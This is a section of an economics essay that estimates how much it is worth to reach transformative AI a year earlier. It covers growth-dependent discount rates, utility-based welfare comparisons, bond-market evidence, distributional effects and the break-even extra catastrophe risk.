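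## Which discount rate, and why it should move with growth

The base case discounts at 5 percent a year, whether the economy grows at 3 percent or 30 percent. Economists disagree about whether the right rate for ordinary projects is 2, 3 or 7 percent, but for transformative AI that disagreement matters much less than the decision to hold the rate fixed while growth rises tenfold.

### Why a later dollar counts for less

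There are four common reasons for discounting:

- Money has other uses, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime.
- People expect to be richer later, and an extra dollar means less to someone who already has more.
- People are impatient, and would rather have a good thing now even if it will be just as good later.
- The future may not come. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year of ending everything, a payment due in ten years has about a 90 percent chance of reaching anyone. This adds one percentage point to the discount rate.

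Governments turn these reasons into a rate using one of two methods. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) call the methods social opportunity cost and social time preference. The first starts from the returns investors can get elsewhere, including the yields on government bonds. The second builds the rate from growth, impatience and the falling value of extra income. The two should roughly agree, because people save until the return just compensates them for waiting.

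### The Ramsey rule

The second method uses the Ramsey formula. Suppose an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c today. Doubling their consumption then halves the value of an extra dollar if η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

The person's consumption grows at a rate g. They give up one dollar today and receive exp(rt) dollars t years later, when impatience has reduced the weight of each dollar by a factor of exp(−δt). The exchange leaves them neither better nor worse off if

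c^(−η) = exp(rt) × exp(−δt) × (c × exp(gt))^(−η)

The c^(−η) on each side cancels. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

r = δ + ηg

The table applies the rule with a pure time preference (δ) of 0.5 percent.

| Growth (g) | Discount rate, η = 1 | Discount rate, η = 1.5 | Discount rate, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |

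A discount rate of 5 percent is reasonable when growth is 3 percent, but at 30 percent growth it requires an η of 0.15, which means that doubling someone's income would reduce the value of their next dollar by only 10 percent. Hardly anyone believes that, and the same η would put the discount rate below 1 percent when growth is 3 percent.

The return on investment in Korinek and Suh's model leads to the same conclusion. The model's automated economy grows at 18 percent, with an impatience of 4 percent and an η of 2. The Ramsey rate is therefore 4 + 2 × 18 = 40 percent, which equals the model's net return on capital. Combining the 18 percent growth with a discount rate of 4 or 5 percent assumes that people would accept a return of 4 or 5 percent when they could earn 40 percent on a new machine.

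The g in the rule is growth in consumption per person, which differs a little from growth in world output. Population growth accounts for almost one percentage point of the present 3 percent growth in output. Consumption may also lag behind output early in a takeoff, while people invest more of their income in new machines. The discount rate would then rise later than output growth. Neither correction lowers the discount rate close to 5 percent once growth reaches 30 percent.

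### The base case with a moving rate

The next table recalculates the gain for the base case, with the discount rate following growth on the early path. Nothing else changes.

| Discount rate | Gain counted to year 5 | Gain counted to year 10 | Gain counted to year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | $165 trillion | $1.7 quadrillion | $99 quadrillion |
| η = 1, from 3.5% to 30.5% | $117 trillion | $529 trillion | $1.8 quadrillion |
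| η = 1.5, from 5% to 45.5% | $92 trillion | $279 trillion | $443 trillion |
| η = 2, from 6.5% to 60.5% | $72 trillion | $162 trillion | $191 trillion |

Using a discount rate that moves with growth lowers the gain by 29 to 56 percent over five years and by at least 98 percent over 25 years. The long-horizon figures were very large because the fixed rate valued a dollar in year 25 at 29 cents, even though people on the early path would by then have hundreds of times today's income.

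The horizon also matters less when the discount rate moves with growth. Extending the count from year 5 to year 25 multiplies the gain by 600 at a fixed 5 percent, but by less than three with η at 2, and counting forever then adds almost nothing more. The sum is finite only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, which the rule guarantees whenever η is at least 1 and δ is positive. But when η is exactly 1, the margin is only δ. The gain then rises slowly to $18.6 quadrillion over an infinite horizon, a total that depends on setting δ, the allowance for impatience, at half a percentage point.

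The discount rate could follow growth on the late path instead of the early one. It would then stay at 3.5 percent for the first five years (with η at 1), and the five-year gain would be $175 trillion rather than $117 trillion. The Ramsey rule is exact only for small changes, when it makes no difference which path sets the rate. Here the early path produces almost twice as much as the late path by year 5, so a dollar is worth less to people on the early path, and no single rate is right for both. Valuing each path at its own rate creates further problems.

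The Manifold commenter partly recognized this and used a "modest, but slightly increasing" rate. The direction is right, but the increase is probably too small. If the rate rises from 5 to 8 percent while growth rises from 3 to 30 percent, the implied η is 0.11, and the five-year gain falls only from $165 trillion to $158 trillion. Over longer periods, a slight increase corrects very little because 30 percent growth still exceeds an 8 percent discount rate by 22 percentage points.

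The commenter's total is more reliable than the method, because the comment describes growth only up to the date when AGI would have arrived anyway. With a full Ramsey rate and η = 1, the base case still gives just over $100 trillion. A seven-year arrival gap gives $267 trillion, about half the figure at a fixed 5 percent discount rate.

### Evidence on impatience and curvature

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked over 200 experts to recommend a discount rate for long-term public projects and to estimate its components. The median recommendation for a risk-free rate was 2 percent, which more than three quarters found acceptable. In the working paper, the mean was 2.27 percent and answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent.

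They disagreed more about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent, and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to figures from the paper quoted in *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. People who think it unfair to count someone's wellbeing for less because they live later usually answer zero. At 30 percent growth, this disagreement hardly affects the discount rate, because ηg is at least 30 percentage points if η is 1 or more.

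Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a rate, partly because it leaves out considerations such as risk. Their departure from the rule is a reason not to treat 30.5 percent as precise. But their consensus around 2 percent doesn't support using a low rate when growth is explosive, because they were thinking of climate policy and infrastructure in an economy growing at ordinary speed.

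The curvature of utility (η) therefore matters most. Freeman and Groom put the likely range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and advise 1.25, up from the Treasury's old value of 1. They recommend the same value for comparing rich and poor people today. At 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. Korinek and Suh use 2, which is above Freeman and Groom's range.

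All of this evidence comes from incomes people have had. Nobody has measured what an extra dollar is worth to a population with 46 times today's average income, the level the base case reaches by year 15. It could be worth much less than an η of 1.25 suggests if people run out of things they want, or more if money can buy things that don't yet exist, such as another century of healthy life. A range of 1 to 2 for η is still a better guess than the 0.15 implied by a fixed rate.

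### Official rates in 2026

Britain lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in the October Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, the University of York (2026) reports. The government will now review the rate every five years.

The old figure came straight from an extended Ramsey rule: 0.5 percent for impatience, plus 1 × 2 percent for growth, plus 1 percent for catastrophe. Freeman and Groom's new calculation is

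0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

The 1.5 is their lower estimate of growth in consumption per person. The last term allows for rare economic disasters, which make safe savings more valuable. They round the result to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields and surveys, then add 1 percentage point for risk. That added point, which used to cover the risk of the end of the world, now reflects the fact that most public projects pay off best when the country is already doing well and an extra pound is worth less.

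The United States has gone the other way. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced two rates for judging regulations, 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment, with a single rate of 2 percent. President Trump revoked that guidance and reinstated the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. For federal programmes, the White House budget office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (OMB, April 2025) restored the 1992 guidelines, which use 7 percent.

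American agencies also have much lower rates for some purposes. For 2026, OMB (2026) gives 1.6 percent after inflation for ten-year projects and 2 percent for 30-year ones. These are forecasts of the government's borrowing costs. Agencies may use them to compare leasing with buying, or to find the cheapest way to do something, but not to decide whether a regulation or public investment is worthwhile.

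The choice between 3 and 7 percent matters less for AI than it looks. At a fixed 3 percent, the base case gives $179 trillion to year 5 and $152 quadrillion to year 25. At a fixed 7 percent, it gives $153 trillion and $65 quadrillion. Both 25-year figures are far above anything in the Ramsey rows.

Neither government designed its rate for this purpose. Freeman and Groom exclude "transformational" projects from their standard 3 percent rate, partly because such projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself." They recommend estimating the effect on people's welfare directly. If a large railway requires that caution, then so does estimating gains in an economy growing at 30 percent.

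### When the right rate is uncertain

Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate lowers the effective rate for distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent and will never change. The expected present value of a future $100 is the average of its present values at the two rates, not its present value at the average rate.

| Years from now | Value at 3% | Value at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
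|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97.04 | $93.24 | $95.14 | 4.98% |
| 10 | $74.08 | $49.66 | $61.87 | 4.80% |
| 50 | $22.31 | $3.02 | $12.67 | 4.13% |
| 100 | $4.98 | $0.09 | $2.53 | 3.68% |
| 200 | $0.25 | $0.0001 | $0.12 | 3.35% |

For next year, the effective rate is almost exactly 5 percent, the midpoint between 3 and 7 percent. After a century, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards 3 percent.

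Uncertainty about the discount rate justifies a declining rate only if the uncertainty is lasting. If the rate varied between 3 and 7 percent from year to year, high and low years would mostly cancel out. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too small and too brief to justify much of a decline. The possibility of a lasting shift to a different growth regime does justify one. Freeman and Groom recommend 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent up to year 125, with no standard rate after that.

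Transformative AI makes the future growth regime uncertain. That uncertainty calls for a lower discount rate on a payment that arrives whatever happens, but not on the present-value gain from reaching transformative AI earlier, because most of that gain arrives only if growth is fast, which is when an extra dollar is worth least.

If growth over the next decade is equally likely to be 3 or 20 percent a year, and η is 1, the discount rates are 3.5 and 20.5 percent. A certain $100 in ten years is then worth the average of $70.47 and $12.87 today, or about $42. If the $100 arrives only when growth is fast, it is worth half of $12.87, or about $6. Applying the average discount factor to the expected payment of $50 would instead give $21. Using Weitzman's declining rate for the gain from AI would therefore overstate it more than threefold in this example.

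### What bond yields show about expected growth

If fast growth raises the discount rate, investors who expect fast growth should already be demanding more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this link in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to infer investors' beliefs about AI. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Under standard theory, both beliefs raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

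The argument holds even if investors don't know whether OpenAI, Nvidia or a firm that doesn't yet exist will earn the profits from AI, because a change in growth across the whole economy should affect even government bonds. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of their argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or the market was wrong and anyone who recognized this could profit by betting on higher rates.

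How much rates should rise depends on how confident investors are. Consider a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in T years, and let p be the probability that by then AI has either made people enormously rich or killed them. In those cases the dollar is worth almost nothing to its owner. The bond's price therefore falls by a factor of 1 − p, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

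| Probability (p) | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

These are upper limits, because a dollar keeps some value unless growth has been extreme. A one in four chance of explosive growth within 30 years therefore adds at most one percentage point to the 30-year rate. This is Weitzman's effect again, because the bond's price depends almost entirely on the futures without explosive growth. Low long-term rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but only weak evidence about whether they give it a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance.

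Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. In early December 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.95 percent above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real yield reached 3.02 percent on 20 August (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) compares ordinary and inflation-protected ten-year bonds and finds that most of the rise in ordinary yields between late February and late September came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

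If the 30-year real rate without AI would be 2 percent, roughly the figure that both the British review and OMB use, the extra point corresponds to a probability of about 26 percent. That is an upper bound, because heavy government borrowing, tighter monetary policy and borrowing to build data centres could also explain the higher rate. Borrowing for data centres raises real rates even if lenders expect nothing more than a profitable new industry. A worldwide growth explosion should also raise British rates, but Freeman and Groom report a 30-year real yield of only 2.2 percent in Britain in June. The comparison is rough because the two countries' bonds track different measures of inflation.

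Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods can make it more valuable. Someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save for it, and that saving would push interest rates down.

Interest rates could also diverge from the return on capital if people want to be wealthy when AI arrives. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine their future share of AI labour. They accept a lower return on capital for that advantage, while one-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. The two official methods of choosing a discount rate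 would then produce quite different rates.

The simplest objection is that most bond investors may not be thinking about AGI. Chow and colleagues allow for this, since mispricing is their second explanation for low rates. Bond prices are a good summary of what many investors know, but pension funds and central banks have little experience of pricing an unprecedented change. The rise in yields since 2023 doesn't settle the matter, because concern about the deficit would have raised yields in much the same way as expectations about AI.

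Even a perfectly informed market would not give us the discount rate for the base case, because today's yields average over every arrival date that investors consider possible, including never. On the early path, AI has already arrived, and lenders would want something close to the Ramsey rate for the growth they could see. McCluskey's interest-rate forecasts fit this pattern, with a higher rate on the path without a pause.

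## Does discounted output measure what people gain?

For a change as large as earlier AI, adding up discounted dollars can misstate how much people gain, and sometimes whether they gain or lose. Governments and development banks use present value to judge bridges, clinics and power lines, which leave the rest of the economy much as it was. In the base case, by contrast, the early path produces almost twice as much as the late one after five years, and the gap is still widening.

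### A method for small projects

A project is worth the change it makes to people's utility, or wellbeing. If people would consume c without the project and it adds Δ, the change is u(c + Δ) − u(c). Discounted cash flow replaces this with u′(c) × Δ, the number of extra dollars times the value of one extra dollar. *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2010) shows that when these two amounts are equal, a positive present value guarantees that the project raises welfare. The approximation is close for small projects but fails for large ones, because it values the last extra dollar as much as the first.

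With logarithmic utility (η = 1), treating the proportional gain in consumption as the gain in utility overstates the benefit of a project that adds 10 percent to a year's consumption by about 5 percent. In year 5 of the base case, the early path has 96 percent more output than the late one. The gain in utility is ln 1.96, or 0.67, so this shortcut's estimate of 0.96 is 43 percent too high. By year 10, the estimate is more than twice the true gain.

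Dietz and Hepburn also found that discounting cash flows can mistake a gain for a loss or a loss for a gain, even for projects that are small next to a doubling of world output. One example is a global programme to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, which they simulated over 200 years in a standard model of climate and the economy. With η at 1 and pure time preference at 1 percent, the programme raises welfare. But the discount rate has to be based on a projection of growth, and with two of the three projections they tried, the discounted cash flows add up to a loss. The other example is a hydroelectric dam in Laos that cost roughly a tenth of the country's yearly consumption to build. Discounting gives the wrong sign for the dam when η is between 3 and 3.75, which is high but within the range of 1 to 4 that they say economists often consider appropriate.

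### Giving each path its own rate

An obvious repair is to discount each path at its own Ramsey rate, so that the faster path gets the higher rate. Suppose that people consume all output, population is constant and η is 1. The Ramsey rate at time t is then δ + g(t), where g(t) is the path's growth rate at that time. Let G(t) be all the growth accumulated from now until t. Then

output at time t = Y0 × exp(G(t))

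discount factor at time t = exp(−δt − G(t))

discounted output at time t = Y0 × exp(−δt)

Growth cancels out, so discounted output summed over all future years equals Y0 / δ for any output path. If δ is 2 percent, the sum is 50 years of present output, or $6.4 quadrillion, whether transformative AI arrives today, in a century or never, so the present-value gain from reaching it earlier is zero.

People on the early path are better off, so the method must be at fault. It values every dollar of a year's consumption at what the last dollar is worth to people. If a town's water supply doubles and the price of water halves, everyone has more to drink, but the total value of the water at market prices stays the same.

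The result is worse when η is 2. Growth of 3 percent forever is worth 20 years of present output, while growth of 30 percent forever is worth only 3.1 years. If AI makes growth jump from 3 to 30 percent, getting it a year sooner appears to leave the world worse off by 0.82 years of present output.

### Comparing utility on the two paths

A sounder repair adds up utility on each path, subtracts, and only then converts the difference to today's dollars:

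Gain = (1 / u′(c0)) × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of [u(c_early(t)) − u(c_late(t))] × exp(−δt) dt

Here c0 is present consumption and u′(c0) = c0^(−η) is the value of one more dollar today. The only discounting left is for impatience, because the utility function already makes an extra dollar worth less to richer people.

In a simple case, growth jumps from 3 to 30 percent on the day AI arrives, which is today on the early path and a year from now on the late path. Pure time preference is 2 percent and population is constant.

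**With η = 1**, utility is ln c. The early path pulls ahead by 0.27 in logarithms during the first year, which means 31 percent more consumption, and it keeps that lead forever. The gain is

c0 × 0.27 × (1 − exp(−0.02)) / 0.02² = 13.4 × c0

**With η = 2**, utility is −1/c. Discounted utility on the two paths is

early: −(1/c0) × 1 / 0.32 = −3.125 / c0

late: −(1/c0) × [(1 − exp(−0.05)) / 0.05 + exp(−0.05) / 0.32] = −3.948 / c0

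The difference is 0.82 / c0, and multiplying by c0² gives a gain of 0.82 × c0. Discounting each path at its own rate gave −0.82 × c0.

If people consume all of today's $128 trillion, the gain from one year is $1.7 quadrillion with η at 1 and $105 trillion with η at 2. The first is 16 times the second because the two values of η give very different weight to gains for people who are already rich. When η is 1, a 31 percent rise in consumption is worth as much to a billionaire as to a farm labourer. Each later year then adds as much as the first, except for the discount for impatience, and 83 percent of the gain comes after year 10.

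When η is 2, the same percentage rise in consumption is worth less to richer people. In year 1, the early path's lead is worth 23 percent of a year's present consumption. In year 10, people on the late path consume 15 times as much as people do now, and the lead is worth 1.5 percent. About 95 percent of the gain comes in the first ten years. Utility, which is −1/c in this case, also never rises above zero, so even unlimited consumption for a year is worth no more than an extra year's present consumption.

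The larger figure is also more sensitive to assumptions. Lowering pure time preference from 2 to 0.5 percent raises it from 13.4 years of present consumption to 54, while the smaller figure rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. If the boost to growth ends after 20 years on each path, the larger figure falls from 13.4 to 4.4, while the smaller one barely changes from 0.82.

The figure of 13.4 years of consumption is an exchange rate for small sacrifices, not an amount anyone could actually give up. It implies that a one in a thousand chance of getting AI a year sooner is worth about 1.3 percent of this year's consumption. Dietz and Hepburn convert utility to money differently, by finding the one-off addition to present consumption that would raise utility by the same amount. In this example, that addition is 4.6 years of consumption with η at 2, and over 600,000 years with η at 1, because people would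 have to consume the whole sum at once.

The next table applies the utility comparison to the base case, with a pure time preference of 0.5 percent. The other rows repeat earlier results.

| Method | Gain to year 5 | Gain to year 10 | Gain to year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output discounted at 5% | $165 trillion | $1.7 quadrillion | $99 quadrillion |
| Output at the early path's Ramsey rate, η = 1 | $117 trillion | $529 trillion | $1.8 quadrillion |
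| Utility, η = 1 | $141 trillion | $834 trillion | $3.2 quadrillion |
| Output at the early path's Ramsey rate, η = 2 | $72 trillion | $162 trillion | $191 trillion |
| Utility, η = 2 | $105 trillion | $369 trillion | $480 trillion |

Discounting at the early path's Ramsey rate always understates the gain, because it values all the extra output at what the last dollar is worth to the richer population. Discounting at the late path's rate overstates it. With η at 1, the late path's rate gives $175 trillion through year 5, compared with $141 trillion when the gain is measured by utility. Plain discounting at 5 percent is a tolerable approximation over five years, but over 25 years its estimate is about 30 times too high with η at 1 and 200 times too high with η at 2.

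### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Economists have a related way of valuing small changes in the speed of progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Matt Clancy, an economist at Coefficient Giving, supposes that US income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, then returns to growing by 2 percent. He first calculates the value of the extra growth by hand.

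- Income per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90. Across 340 million Americans, that comes to $30.6 billion a year.
- The gain lasts, because later growth builds on a higher base. The average American is about 40 and might work until 65, and 25 years of the extra income add up to $765 billion.
- Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year. Progress that is 5 percent faster adds another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, for each person.
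- At $282,000 for a year of life, the bottom of the US health department's range, those days are worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion in all.

The total is about $1.2 trillion. This version ignores discounting, population change and people not yet born. Clancy's fuller model includes all three and also gives $1.2 trillion with its default settings. Valuing a year of life at $1.5 million, the top of the department's range, would raise the health part to about $2.6 trillion.

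The fuller model, which Clancy explains in *What is progress worth?*, compares two futures. In one, a policy speeds up progress for a year. In the other, there is no policy, but people receive just enough cash each year to make them indifferent between the two futures. The policy's value is the amount of money that, invested today at a market interest rate, would pay for all those transfers. The model follows both futures for 300 years, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the page that hosts the calculator.

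This is a good way to put health and income on one scale, but it doesn't avoid the problem of large changes. If the two futures differ only in income, the cash needed to make up for the missing progress each year equals that year's income gap. Discounting those gaps at a market rate repeats the original present-value calculation. That is fine for a change of 0.1 percent, because the policy barely affects interest rates or the value of an extra dollar. With transformative AI, the two futures would have very different interest rates, and nobody in the future where AI arrives later could finance the transfers, because that economy wouldn't produce enough goods for the money to buy.

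Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, come closer to the question of earlier arrival. They imagine stopping all innovation for one year, then resuming with the same projects. Every later level of productivity arrives a year late, so income is lower by one year's growth, g, in every future year. The present value of the loss is g / r times a year's output, where r is the discount rate. With American growth of 1.8 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, that is 36 percent of a year's output. The skipped research would have cost 2.7 percent of a year's output, so each dollar spent on research returns about $13.

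For Clancy's extra 0.1 percent, the formula gives 2 percent of a year's American output, or $612 billion. The yearly loss grows with income, and Jones and Summers replace r with r − g when they adjust for delays. With 2 percent growth, that raises the figure to about $1 trillion. Clancy's $765 billion for income lies between the two.

The adjusted formula also explains the 13.4 years. Under log utility and the Ramsey rule, r − g equals the rate of pure time preference, δ, so the loss from a year's delay is the growth missed divided by δ. If AI adds 27 percentage points to growth and δ is 0.02, the loss is 0.27 / 0.02 = 13.5 years of consumption. The exact figure is slightly lower because the lead from earlier AI takes a year to build up.

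High returns to past research don't by themselves make faster progress the best use of money. A Coefficient Giving report that draws on this method concluded that science policy and advocacy for high-skill immigration would probably meet the funder's threshold for funding, but it left the funder fairly sceptical that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

### From Clancy's figure to an argument against pausing

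Marginal Revolution's post *Séb Krier* quotes Krier, who works on AI policy, applying Clancy's result to AI. He reasons that if one year of slightly faster growth is worth a trillion dollars, a pause would give up enormous value over time. He adds that absolute poverty would stay higher and that people would die needlessly while medical advances were delayed. He accepts that "some version" of a pause may deserve consideration in some circumstances, but thinks delaying technology should require very strong evidence.

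If a pause delays all later progress by a year, income stays lower than it would have been for as long as growth continues, just as it stays higher in Clancy's example.

Clancy's $1.2 trillion can't be scaled up in proportion to growth to value AI. AI that adds 27 percentage points of growth has 270 times the effect of Clancy's 0.1, which would imply $324 trillion for the United States alone. That multiplication ignores the curvature of utility, which makes no difference to the value of an effect as small as 0.1 points but changes the value for AI by a factor of 16, from about $25 trillion to $410 trillion of American consumption. The value also depends heavily on AI raising growth for a long time. If AI doubles output once and growth then returns to normal, a year's delay is equivalent to losing only about 0.7 years of present consumption under log utility.

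Clancy's calculation also applies to broadly shared progress, and it counts gains in income and health without subtracting anything for new dangers. His earlier paper, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023), weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it lets more people engineer deadly viruses sooner. If civilisation itself is safe, faster science is worth having as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 percent of people a year, and the forecasts he trusts most are far below that.

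Once he includes the possible end of civilisation, the case for faster science becomes "considerably murkier". Specialists' forecasts of extinction risk were 140 times those of superforecasters. In one version of the model that uses the specialists' forecasts, anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. The report leaves out risks from AI, partly because companies rather than universities drive AI research. But it shows that the benefits of speed alone can't determine whether faster is better, even for an author who thinks those benefits are very large. Krier's high bar for a pause therefore partly reflects a judgement about how dangerous AI is, which the trillion-dollar figure doesn't measure.

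### Longer lives, new goods and free goods

Health may be the largest gain that output misses. At Clancy's lower value for a year of life, one year of ordinary medical progress is worth about $9.6 trillion to Americans, nearly a third of what the country produces in a year. If AI made life expectancy rise ten times as fast, a year's delay would mean 0.9 fewer years of life for each person, worth about $86 trillion in total, or 2.8 years of American output. That is more than three times the consumption gain when η is 2. For people who think extra consumption quickly loses its value, longer lives could be the main reason to want AI sooner.

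Clancy's model draws on *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), which finds that population growth of 1 percent has added as much to welfare as consumption growth of nearly 3 percent, on average across countries since 1960. Diminishing returns again explain the difference, since an extra life brings a whole lifetime of consumption, while extra income only adds to what someone already has. The result depends on accepting that a larger population is better, which many philosophers dispute.

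New goods are a harder problem because they undermine the utility function itself. The banker Nathan Rothschild was very rich when he died of an infection in 1836, but no amount of the goods then on sale could have saved him. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) argues that GDP is a poor guide to welfare when progress comes from new goods such as a cure for his infection. In the paper's example, an economy produces only food, and productivity rises by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes more plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Without the invention, GDP would eventually be far higher, but people would be worse off.

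An economy that makes vastly more of today's goods could have explosive measured growth but only modest gains in wellbeing, which is the case that an η of 2 describes. Trammell and Jones point out, though, that new and better goods can raise the upper bound on utility. If AI brings medicines and experiences that money can't buy today, 0.82 years is too low.

One proposal is to measure welfare through the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Someone whose life has got better should be willing to pay more to keep it. By this measure, the lifetime utility of Americans has risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by the usual method. But the result is very sensitive to interest rates. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the yield on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen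 by more than half. The method is promising for checking past growth, but too unstable for estimating the gain from AI.

Free goods are missing from output because they have no price. In a paper for an IMF forum, Schreyer argues that official statistics would need estimates of what people would have paid for free digital products, and that including these would cause practical and conceptual problems. Output also leaves out unpaid household work, as City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) notes. A robot that cooks and cleans at home would add its purchase price to output, but not the value of the hours it frees. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, measured output can fall while the pupil learns just as much.

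### Investment counted twice

Output also includes things that benefit nobody yet. When a factory builds a machine, statisticians add the machine to GDP, and later they add the goods it helps produce. Barro (2020), in *Double-Counting of Investment*, points out that the present value of the machine's services equals its cost, so a sum of discounted GDP counts the machine twice. The present value of consumption is the better measure. VoxEU's *Double counting investment* reports that GDP overstates what people can consume by 28 percent in an ordinary economy.

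The error would be much larger in an economy that grows by building machines. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, people invest 56 percent of output and consume 44 percent, so output overstates consumption by 127 percent.

Gains in consumption can also come later than gains in output. In year 5 of the base case, the early path produces $292 trillion and the late path $149 trillion. If people consume 44 percent of output on the early path and 80 percent on the late path, they consume $128 trillion and $119 trillion respectively. The early path is then ahead by $143 trillion in output but only $9 trillion in consumption. If those shares applied from the start, people on the early path would consume less than people on the late path for more than four years while they built the machines.

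The five-year gain is still of some use. Most of what the new machines will produce comes after year 5, so a five-year total counts the machines roughly once, at cost. Double counting becomes serious over a longer horizon because the total then includes both the machines and decades of their output. An estimate that runs to year 25 should therefore use consumption instead of output. The utility figures in the table above are too high to the extent that people invest rather than consume.

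### Who receives the gains

Simon Kuznets, who designed the American national accounts, warned in 1934 that nobody can measure a country's welfare without knowing how it divides its income. The effect of distribution on welfare is easy to calculate under log utility. Suppose the richest tenth receive half of all income, and output doubles.

| Who gets the extra output | Equivalent rise in everyone's income |
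|---|---|
| An equal amount for each person | 157% |
| Everyone in proportion to present income | 100% |
| Only the richest tenth | 12% |

Discounted output is the same in all three rows. Coefficient Giving's estimate for developing countries avoids this problem by giving a 1 percent rise in income the same value for rich and poor, but most of the other figures in this field are calculated as if the world were one person.

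Economists don't agree on which row is most likely. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a review of the literature, notes that in Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. It also stresses that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains, and that a total of consumption or utility leaves many questions about what would make a good life after AGI unanswered. If wages collapse and a few people own the machines, the bottom row could be close to the truth unless governments redistribute.

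Even workers who eventually find new jobs can lose a great deal before they do. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions that end with the same share of work automated. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of full adoption, and the other takes 4.4 years. Retraining centres can take only a limited number of people at a time, so the faster transition creates longer queues and more people give up waiting. In the slower transition, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent in the faster one. When displacement peaks in the slower transition, each additional displaced worker imposes a loss on the others in the queue equivalent to 1.29 years of average earnings.

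The faster transition pays off if AI raises labour productivity by at least 12 percent, counting only market output, or by at least 7.2 percent if one also values the time of people who have stopped working. Transformative AI would exceed both thresholds many times over. But neither threshold gives extra weight to workers who lose their jobs, and an overall gain doesn't compensate them.

The harm from job loss comes from the speed of the transition rather than its date. If AI arrives a year sooner and spreads at the same pace, the same number of people lose their jobs, one year earlier. A delay helps them only if governments and firms use the time to expand retraining, or if the delay makes the transition more gradual.

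## Catastrophe risk and the very long future

The estimates so far assume that getting AI sooner doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. That assumption fails if developers would use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose that arriving a year earlier gains G but raises the chance of losing a future worth V by Δp. Earlier arrival then pays only if

G > Δp × V

The largest extra risk worth accepting for that year is therefore G / V.

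### The break-even risk

G and V have to be calculated from the same utility function, because an assumption that makes extra consumption more valuable also makes losing the future worse. G comes from the earlier example, in which growth jumps from 3 to 30 percent. With a pure time preference of 2 percent and a constant population, getting AI a year sooner is worth 13.4 years of present consumption when η is 1 and 0.82 years when η is 2.

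V also depends on how much better it is to be alive than dead. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from a typical American value of about $250,000 for a year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If present consumption is 1 and death has zero utility, a year's utility is 6 + ln c when η is 1, and 7 − 1/c when η is 2. The added constant doesn't affect G, because it is the same on both paths.

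| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one year (G) | 13.4 years of consumption | 0.82 years |
| Value of the future (V) | 6/0.02 + 0.30/0.02² = 1,050 years | 7/0.02 − 1/0.32 = 347 years |
| Break-even extra risk (G / V) | 1.3% | 0.24% |

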